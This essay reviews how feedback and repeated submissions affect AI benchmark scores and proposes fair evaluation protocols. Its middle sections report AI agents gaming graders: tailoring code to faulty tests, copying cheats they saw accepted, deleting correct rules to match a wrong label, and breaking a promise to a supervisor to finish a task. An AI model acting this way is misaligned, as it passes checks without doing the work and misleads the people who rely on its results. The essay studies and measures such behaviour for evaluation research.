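MLE-bench ranks agents against people on Kaggle's private leaderboards, which those people couldn't see when they chose their final submissions. An agent that sees its private scores has an advantage over them and over agents that follow the same restriction. WeirdML compares models with one another and gives each one five submissions, and improving a solution with feedback is one of the skills it is meant to test. Its score is the best test accuracy a model reaches in those five submissions, which is different from the accuracy of the model's chosen program on new data.

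The *leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, defines cheating as altering the benchmark in a way that gives the agent an advantage or task-specific information. WeirdML itself supplies the test accuracy, so a model that uses it has not altered the benchmark. On MLE-bench, a team that passes the private score to its agent removes a restriction that the designers deliberately imposed.

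Taking the best of five scores can raise results even when every model follows the same rules, and it helps some models more than others. If one model always writes programs that score 80%, its best of five is 80%. If another averages 78% with a standard deviation of 5 points, its best of five averages 83.8%, so it ranks higher despite being less accurate on average. Feedback may also explain less of the improvement than the setup suggests. In an early comparison of three models on WeirdML's first version, five submissions with feedback did only slightly better than five first attempts without it.

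In WeirdML's agentic version, a model can explore the training data and test its own code before using any of its five submissions. GPT-5.5 scored 88.3%, up from its best result of 84.9% on the ordinary version, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, up from 76.4%. Both versions allowed five scored submissions, so extra test scores can't explain the gains. The agents could do more work on the training data between submissions.

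Both models also got around the 120-second limit on each submitted program by training a model in advance and pasting its weights into the submission as text. The program then only had to make predictions. Opus did this on five of the 17 tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. WeirdML kept the results because no rule forbade the method.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, also makes feedback part of the test, to measure how well agents learn from experience. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and can submit their work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. The software also scores their work at fixed intervals without showing them the results. These scores show progress between submissions, but they come from the same judge, so they can't show whether agents have fitted their work to that judge's cases. The main curves plot the best score so far, which can rise through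 repeated attempts alone. In a separate comparison, agents that kept their experience did better than agents that started afresh, which is better evidence of learning.

In a contest on AIcrowd, teams see public scores as they develop programs that work on small neural networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an organiser explains that each team can then choose up to two submissions, which the organisers run again on newly generated networks. Teams can use the public scores freely during development, but any advantage that depends on the public networks disappears in the final test.

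## What does a grade teach about the grader?

A grade shows only what the grader accepted, which may differ from what was correct. If a program's advantage depends on the grader's mistakes, rerunning the program on new data, as the AIcrowd contest does, doesn't remove that advantage when the same grader marks the new items.

Such differences are common even in carefully checked benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent succeeds at a software-repair task if its code passes hidden tests taken from the original developers' fix. In one task, a date form shouldn't crash when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the task. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models look for tests that reject reasonable solutions. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in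 a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, loosened the flagged tests in Verified, 61% of 2,186 rejected programs passed. Part of that comes from the loosening itself, since 29% of rejected programs also passed when Claude had to loosen tests that neither model had flagged.

Graders also accept wrong programs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in Verified and rejected about 20% of the programs that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). One original test tried only passwords stored as text, so it accepted 25 programs that failed on other types of data. Software engineers studied this problem in earlier program-repair systems. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), they called a wrong program that passes every test a "plausible patch".

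### A delivery rule with one wrong test

Suppose a shop wants a program that charges 5 dollars for delivery but makes it free for orders of 50 dollars or more. The grader has three tests. The first requires a 5 dollar charge for an order of 20 dollars, the second requires free delivery for an order of 80, and the third wrongly requires a 5 dollar charge for an order of exactly 50.

A shop asks for free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more, and the model's first program does this. The grader rejects it and shows the failed test. The model's second program gives free delivery only above 50 dollars, and the grader accepts it. The next task is to add a gift to orders of 100 dollars or more. If the model remembers the accepted program, it may write "more than 100" instead. The grader will accept that too if its tests wrongly exclude orders of exactly 100 dollars.

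With 20 such tasks and one submission for each, the model learns from its first rejection and gets the other 19 "right".

| Model | Score from the flawed grader | Score from a correct grader |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the description every time | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the tests after the first rejection | 95% | 5% |

This gain carries over to new items, and it would disappear if the tester shuffled the grades. Neither result shows that the model has improved at the task.

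### What agents did after seeing an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what agents do when they see that a grader has accepted a wrong program. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, and recorded the designs and predictions in advance. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Each programming problem had a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted tailoring code to pass the faulty test as cheating.

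When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could read one another's graded programs, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves may explain part of this gap, because agents saw a cheat only on problems where a teammate had already cheated, and cheating may be more likely on some problems than on others. Experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty. In those, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 96% of the time with one. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

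The high starting rate for Luna probably came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they had that sentence and no record of other work. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. An agent can therefore act on the grader's rule before it sees a grade.

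Agents were much less likely to copy a cheating program when the record labelled it "rejected" instead of "accepted", though most still did. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

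Vaid gives two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the effect of changing only the label supports this. The record may instead supply a method, since the cheat is working code for a test that every correct program fails. The copying of rejected cheats supports this explanation. Cheating could also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% of agents on one problem when the honest ones posted no warnings, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing honest work fail. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none who saw an empty record.

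The lesson could also carry over to another problem. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on keeping the conversation.

### Repeated attempts at a faulty test

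Vaid's problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark whose tests contradict the task descriptions. The paper also measured the effect of repeated submissions with test feedback. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. On the impossible versions, where passing means violating the description, it raised the pass rate from 33% to 38%.

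The agents could read the tests from the start, so they learned less from the feedback than they would have if the test cases had been hidden. Several submissions also give an agent more chances to pass, even if it learns nothing. The five-point increase is therefore a poor estimate of how much the agents learned from the grades.

When agents could stop and ask for a person to intervene, GPT-5's pass rate on the impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On a separate set of programming problems, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% with a loose prompt but 1% with one that told it to stop and identify flawed tests. Some of this behaviour may therefore come from unclear instructions about whether the description or the tests take priority.

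In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two visible tests and left the others unchanged. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test, which might be correct or faulty, while hidden tests measured whether the program worked. In one example, the first program passed all 16 hidden tests. The model then changed it to satisfy a faulty visible test, and the new program failed most of the hidden ones.

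All six models became less accurate over repeated attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved over repeated attempts when the tests were correct. For most models, the most common error was to conclude that they had misunderstood the task description and write a program for a different problem.

Better tests can make the same process useful. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a Qwen model's repairs got worse when it used tests written by Qwen and better when it used tests written by GPT-5.6.

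Researchers use the term *in-context reward hacking* when a model exploits flawed feedback without any change to its weights. An earlier study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), used one language model both to write essays and to judge them. It defined reward hacking as a significant divergence between the judge's scores and human ratings based on the same criteria. Under that definition, a model can hack a reward without intending to deceive anyone.

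The same thing can happen when a search program rewrites a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program used to improve the instructions for an automated compliance review. One of its reference labels was wrong, and the program deleted correct compliance rules to match that label.

### A habit from training or a lesson from the test?

How a model responds to a grade also depends on its training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied *reward-seeking*, the tendency to do what the model believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty,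 and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
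| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of each version had the same task, so the difference between them came from beliefs they already held, not from a grade during the test. The larger difference in the late version suggests that training had made o3 more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. The trend was weaker on some of their other coding tests.

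In Vaid's experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed, so Luna's rise from 44% to 96% came from information in the record. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record and never cheated, and this difference between the models is more likely to come from training. A tester can measure what a model learns from feedback by varying the feedback it gets, and can compare the dispositions that training produces by giving differently trained models the same feedback.

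Training can also weaken the disposition. Chen and colleagues found 229 attempts with reward-hacking errors from Qwen3 8B before training it on programming problems and 855 afterwards. When they included faulty feedback in the training, the number fell to 85. The model trained this way did slightly worse on another programming benchmark, possibly because it had become too reluctant to act on correct feedback.

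### Learning a convention or a mistake?

A model that follows a strange test may be trying to do the job properly. Task descriptions leave things out, and a failed test may be the only way to discover that a form should return "0-0-0". Højmark and colleagues had a related problem in their early experiments, where models inferred what one party wanted from documents about another, so their main experiments gave the grader and the other party opposite preferences.

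One of Vaid's experiments gives some evidence of how much of the copying this innocent explanation accounts for. A note beside the accepted cheat said that the test was known to be faulty, so agents no longer had reason to treat the test as an unstated requirement. With the note, GPT-4.1's copying rate fell from 86% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61% to 32%, but Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. The innocent explanation could therefore account for about half of the copying by the first two models, or less if the note also worked as a warning, but for little of Luna's.

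A second, independent grader can show whether the feedback made the program do its job better or only made it follow the first grader's conventions. This grader should mark the versions from before and after the feedback on whether they do the job, without requiring those conventions.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) reports enough results to try this comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its code until it passed a model-generated test, and the benchmark's hidden tests then served as a second grader. Of the 22 revisions that passed the first test, 14 failed the hidden tests and 8 passed, including 1 whose code had already passed them before revision. Two other programs went from passing the hidden tests to failing them. If those two were among the 22, then 7 revisions went from failing to passing, 1 passed both times, 2 went from passing to failing,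 and 12 failed both times.

| Second grader's verdict before and after | Likely meaning | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | The feedback helped with the task | 7 |
| Right, then right | The model learned a harmless convention, or changed only the test | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | The model followed the first grader's mistake | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | The model satisfied the first grader without solving the task | 12 |

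Although 64% of the accepted revisions failed the hidden tests, few correct programs became wrong. Most of the failures had been wrong from the start, and the feedback had only made them acceptable to the initial grader. Some of the revisions that failed may have been correct, because the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests can be too strict.

A gap between two graders is harder to interpret without the earlier verdict. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) let agents see tests of individual software features but withheld tests that combined them. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. However, combining features is harder than building them separately, so ordinary bugs could also produce a gap. If the hidden score fell as the visible score rose, that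 would be stronger evidence that the feedback had misled the agent.

The second grader also needs to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each grader accepts 20% of wrong programs. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. If both use tests based on the same misunderstanding, both could still accept 20%. And if the agent sees the second grader's verdict and tries again, it can learn that grader's mistakes as well. Vaid recommends marking a program as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many wrong programs from becoming examples for other agents.

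## Which evaluation protocol is fair for which purpose?

A separate grader can show whether feedback improved an agent's work, but whether that improvement should count toward the score depends on what the score is supposed to predict.

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. One solves 70% of tasks and never learns. The other starts at 55%, and each graded task closes 2% of the remaining gap between its accuracy and 80%. The learner averages 64% over 50 tasks and 77.5% over 500, and the two agents' averages are equal at about 112 tasks. A test that withheld every grade would score them 70% and 55%, which ranks them correctly for a company with 50 tasks but not for one with 500.

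### Four quantities

*Ability before the test*, $A_0$, is the expected accuracy of the system, as supplied, on new items. *Ability to revise*, which Seq@K measures, is the chance of solving an item within a few attempts when feedback follows each failure. *Ability to improve over a stream* is $A_m - A_0$, where $A_m$ is the accuracy on new items after $m$ graded ones. *Performance in use* is the average result over a stated period of work, with the memory, tools and feedback available in the workplace. For the learner above, $A_0$ is 55%, the improvement after 50 tasks is 16 points, and performance over those 50 tasks is 64%.

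Each quantity needs its own protocol:

| | Ability before the test | Ability to revise | Improvement over a stream | Performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Fresh for each item | Earlier attempts at the same item | Memory kept during practice, then frozen | Whatever the system normally keeps |
| **Order** | Any | Any | Several random orders | The order in which work arrives |
| **Feedback** | None until all answers are fixed | One stated kind after each failure | A grade after each practice item, none on final items | What users and tools really provide, with the usual delay |
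| **Attempts** | One | Up to K | One per item | As many as the work allows, with their cost |
| **Stopping rule** | The last item | First success or K failures | A number of practice items chosen beforehand | The system decides when its work is finished |
| **Final data** | Held-out items | Held-out items, with a second grader | Held-out items that are new to the memory | A later period of work |

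A tester measuring the ability a model had before the test can still run it five times on each item, as long as the score is the average of the runs. Reporting the best of the five would make the score Pass@5. A tester measuring performance in use can't use the answer key to decide when the system stops, because people using the system for work don't have one.

A test can also allow learning but lower the score for the actions it takes. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of small turn-based games with no instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. If a human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a \ge h$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ on that level. With a baseline of 20, an agent that explores for 10 actions and then wins in 10 more scores 100%, while one that explores for 30 before the same winning moves scores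 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

Counting exploration against an agent's score works only if the game is new to the agent. Bedi (2026), writing for the software company Agno, reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the 25 public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about them. This is a good result for a shared memory, but the exploration had already taken place in another model's runs.

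### Withhold, include or disclose?

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* explains that withholding feedback is meant to put every test-taker, human or AI, through the same procedure, so that nobody gains from extra information, context, strategy or answers. Grades make the test unequal even when everyone may see them, because a developer who can make 1,000 submissions learns more than one who can make five. Another reason to withhold grades is that some work allows only one try. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account can learn from the mistake, but the money may be gone. When an agent gets no grades until after its last answer, the score estimates how often it makes that first mistake.

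The case for including feedback is that a test without it may measure a product that nobody uses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. The harness, the software that passes text between the model and the game, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

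The models never see their score during play, but each move returns a new picture of the game and the current level. The benchmark expects an agent to learn from this feedback, so an evaluation that deletes it can't measure how well the agent learns from it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but that doesn't explain a threefold difference on the same games.

An evaluation that includes everything a developer might add goes too far in the other direction. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Part of that gain came from the researchers' knowledge of what such games require.

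Evaluators can keep both kinds of result if they disclose the conditions behind each. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, accepted general settings available to every customer but not software made for the benchmark. He accepted that different providers would then use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." At launch, the foundation had planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, but by September 2026 it was reporting two conditions. The *standard* harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the *provider adapter* also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

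Labeling a score with its evaluation protocol helps only if people who quote the score keep the label. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra still led by 55 points, rather than 92.

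### What remains in dispute

Specifying what an evaluation is meant to measure resolves much of the disagreement about feedback. A tester who wants to measure the ability a model had before the test has no reason to reveal the grade on a final item, even if that tester strongly favors feedback. Measuring a model's ability to revise, however, requires giving it feedback. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as part of the system being evaluated.

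*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard scores from December 2026 of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With provider adapters, Astra scored 100% and Argon 97.5%. A customer who will use Astra or Argon through its maker's own interface should look mainly at the 2.5-point gap between their adapter scores. A researcher who wants to know how the models manage with the same minimal memory should look at the 20.5-point gap between their standard scores, and an average of the two gaps would not suit either purpose.

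Memory also matters when models are compared with people. The ARC-AGI-3 testers were members of the public who had one attempt at each game, no instructions and no software tools. A code interpreter therefore gives a model an advantage over them, which is why ARC Prize treats runs in which Astra could write and execute its own code as the combined performance of a model and its tools. But the testers could remember why they had made their last move, and a 90-minute session covered about nine games, so they could also use their experience of the format in later games. This gives them an advantage over a model whose harness erases its reasoning after each action. A report of "human level" performance should state whether its standard is equal information, equal tools or equal memory.

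A comparison with human performance should also state which human baseline it uses. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, whereas Bedi used a human baseline of 95.4. This gap arises partly because ARC Prize sets its baseline using only the players who completed a level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. GPT-5.6 Sol's improved score of 38.3% was close to the average tester's estimated score but far below the 95.4 baseline.

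### Seven defences

When the purpose of an evaluation rules out a kind of learning, the tester needs to guard against it, and none of the usual defences is enough by itself.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Learning between items in one run | Learning between submissions | The test can't measure memory |
| Delayed grades | Use of grades during the run | Clues in the questions, and use of the grades next time | The test can't measure revision |
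| Shuffled order | Reliance on one fixed sequence | Learning that works in any order | More runs, to average over orders |
| Submission caps | Long searches by one team | Many teams or accounts that share results | Fewer chances to fix honest bugs |
| Rounded or noisy scores | Use of tiny gains as clues | Large gains, and patterns across many scores | Close competitors look equal |
| Separate feedback and final sets | Fitting the final items through their scores | Mistakes common to both graders, and leaked items | Fewer items for each purpose |
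| New items | Reuse of stored answers | Training on the format | Writing and checking them |

Fresh contexts and delayed grades protect a single run. The next three measures make it harder to learn from repeated submissions, though shuffling does little against a program that recognises each question. Separate feedback and final sets protect the final score no matter how much contestants learn from the feedback, so a competition can leave its feedback fairly open and focus on guarding the final items.

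A cap on each team's submissions does not stop the total from growing as more teams enter. In 2024, 1,430 teams made 17,789 submissions to ARC Prize, or 12.4 each. In 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 across two tracks, or 11.6 each. A per-team limit would have allowed this more than fivefold increase. The total matters if teams pool what they learn, and ARC Prize paid $37,500 midway through the 2026 contest for publicly released solutions. Sharing serves the contest's purpose, but it also lets one team's feedback guide another's design.

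How coarsely scores should be rounded depends on the size of the test. With 100 equally weighted tasks, rounding to the nearest whole percent hides nothing, because each task is worth one point. Rounding to the nearest five would hide most single-task changes but leave many teams tied. When the leaderboard has a single criterion, the Ladder avoids some of that loss of detail by reporting only clear improvements on the best score.

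New items are the most expensive defence. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135 for the final sets. At a minimum of $115 a session, participation fees came to at least $56,000, not counting the cost of writing the games. New items can still have a familiar format. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the benchmark's standard colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is good evidence that the format was in its training data, but not that the test answers were.

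Training on a benchmark's format may also make improvement look more general than it is. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have trained Claude Opus 5 for the skills that ARC-AGI-3 requires, since that model, unlike earlier ones, was developed after the format became public. The outlet had no direct evidence of this, but on a private benchmark of other puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with models it had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3. A separate benchmark like this is the right kind of check, because more games in the ARC-AGI-3 format would have the same problem.

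### How ARC Prize changed its rules

ARC Prize initially used the same hidden tasks for its live leaderboard and its final scoring. Each task in its first benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and draw the output for a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks for their live leaderboards. Contestants had received roughly 10,000 scores on those tasks, and each score could reveal a little about the tasks. Chollet and colleagues proposed larger sets and a separate one for final scoring.

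Developers could learn from the scores which methods suited those 100 tasks and build that knowledge into later entries. The leak probably didn't involve contestants recovering answers one at a time. A blind guess would reveal almost nothing, because even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours has a billion possible contents.

In 2025 the organisers changed the procedure so that the live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks and teams received a private result only once, after the contest, according to the change log for *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept this division in 2026. ARC Prize also ran entries without internet access, which keeps them from sending the tasks elsewhere. It required teams to publish their solutions before receiving official private scores, which stops them from waiting for a good result before agreeing to share.

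Scores from *ARC Prize 2025* suggest why the separate final set was worthwhile. MindsAI fell from 15.42% on an undated list of high scores to 12.64% on the final private set, Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%, and the ARChitects from 16.94% to 16.53%. Such drops would be expected if tuning or selection had raised the earlier scores. But the list doesn't specify which task set it covers, and with 120 tasks each score has a standard error of about three points, so any one of the drops could be due to chance.

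Commercial models create a different risk, because a provider receives the tasks whenever ARC Prize tests its model. The three ARC-AGI-3 sets therefore differ in who gets access:

| Set | Games | Who receives the games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Demonstration and development |
| Semi-private | 55 | Model providers, during tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Private | 55 | A few trusted partners | The competition |

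ARC Prize requires providers to agree that they will keep no data from the semi-private tests. It acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, and plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. The agreement has a cost, too. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the model came with a data-retention requirement. Readers went without a verified score at first so that the questions could stay hidden. (The December results include the later Fable 5.2.)

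Under its current policy, ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of exposure, but this check has problems. It makes sense if the public tasks are easier, because leaked semi-private tasks would raise the semi-private score toward the public one. For ARC-AGI-3, however, ARC Prize now expects semi-private scores to be higher, the reverse of what it reported at launch, so a leak would widen the gap. The gap also narrows without a leak when a model approaches 100% on both sets.

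The ARC-AGI-2 policy for outside submissions accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. Suppose an honest system has a true accuracy of 50% on both kinds of task. If the 120 semi-private tasks were a random draw, its score on them would have a standard error of 4.6 points. The two results would then differ by more than three points about half the time, even if the public score were exactly 50%. Matching the two sets carefully would reduce this problem, but a three-point difference is still weak evidence of overfitting.

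ARC Prize is stricter about feedback to the large laboratories. In its policy, it tells providers that the evaluation is not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated cycles of testing and improvement, but it sets no maximum number of tests. It also limits the cost of a run to $10,000, although each of the 12 Astra runs published in September cost more than $17,000.

The weakest part of the policy is that it uses a single run rather than an average of several. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning, 17.5% with low effort and 38.6% with medium effort. Less reasoning may have helped, or one of those runs may have been unusual. A second run at each setting would help show which.

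### What to put beside a score

The headline Astra figures are the best of six reasoning settings in each condition.

| Item to report | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Play in unfamiliar games with a common, minimal interface | Play in unfamiliar games with the provider's memory features |
| Model setting | Maximum reasoning | High reasoning |
| Information carried forward | Notes the model chose to keep | Hidden reasoning and summaries |
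| Feedback during play | New frames and the current level, no score | New frames and the current level, no score |
| Final data | 55 semi-private games | 55 semi-private games |
| Runs | One per setting | One per setting |
| Order of games | Not given | Not given |
| Earlier tests by the same developer on this set | Not given | Not given |
| Variation between runs | Not given | Not given |
| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
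| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A report on an agent that keeps its memory from one game to the next should include the order of the games among the main results and state whether the model's weights changed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. It never trained on the test games, but one submission switched to a differently trained set of weights after six hours. A reader who didn't know about the switch might attribute any improvement late in the run to learning from the files.

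### A protocol for an agent with memory

Suppose a tester wants to know how much right-or-wrong grades on 100 tasks improve an agent's work on later tasks. The main result is the agent's accuracy on new items after practice with grades, minus its accuracy after the same practice without them. The following design measures it:

1. Prepare 100 practice items, 400 final items and a separate pilot set. Half of the final items should share a rule or method with a practice item, and half should not. Keep the final items away from the developers and from any memory the agent can read.
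2. Fix the model, prompts, tools, memory size and spending limit. Write down the main comparison before the first run.
3. Draw ten random orders of the practice items. Use each order twice in each of three conditions: true grades, shuffled grades and no grades. Start every run with an empty memory.
4. Allow one answer per practice item. In the two graded conditions, show the grade after the agent has fixed its answer and before the next item. Continue to item 100 whatever the score, and count a crash or timeout as a wrong answer.
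5. Freeze the memory. Give the agent 100 of the final items, each in a fresh context with a read-only copy of the memory and no feedback. Rotate the selection so that every final item appears in five of the 20 runs of each condition.
6. Give the same selections to the agent with an empty memory. This fourth condition measures its ability before practice.
7. Grade all the final answers together after the last run, and have a second, independent grader mark them as well.

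The design takes 6,000 practice answers and 8,000 final ones. Whether that is enough depends on how much the gain varies. For $J$ orders, $R$ runs per order, $n$ final items in total and $m$ of them in each run, the standard error of the main result is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_o^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{JR}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{JRm}}.$$

The four variances describe differences between orders, between repeated runs, between items, and in individual answers. As invented planning values, let the gain have a standard deviation of 3 points between orders and 2 between runs, and let the item and answer variances be 0.06 and 0.24. With the numbers in the protocol, the standard error is

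$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0009}{10}+\frac{0.0004}{20}+\frac{0.06}{400}+\frac{0.24}{2000}}=0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. A true gain of about 5.5 points would then pass the usual 5% significance test roughly 80% of the time. Running one order 20 times would cost the same, but the standard error would be 3.5 points. Giving the agent all 400 final items in every run would reduce it only from 1.9 points to 1.7, at the price of 24,000 more answers.

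The tester should replace these planning values with estimates from the pilot set. If several final items depend on one rule, their gains will be correlated, so the test needs more rules, not just more items. A gain on only the related half of the final set would mean the agent had learned particular rules or methods, while a gain on both halves would suggest it had learned something broader. Each half has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a small difference between them could easily be due to chance.

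The report should give all four conditions, the results for each order, the accuracy at each position during practice, and the cost. If the developers then use the results to improve the agent, the 400 final items count as reused, and the next version needs to be tested on new ones.
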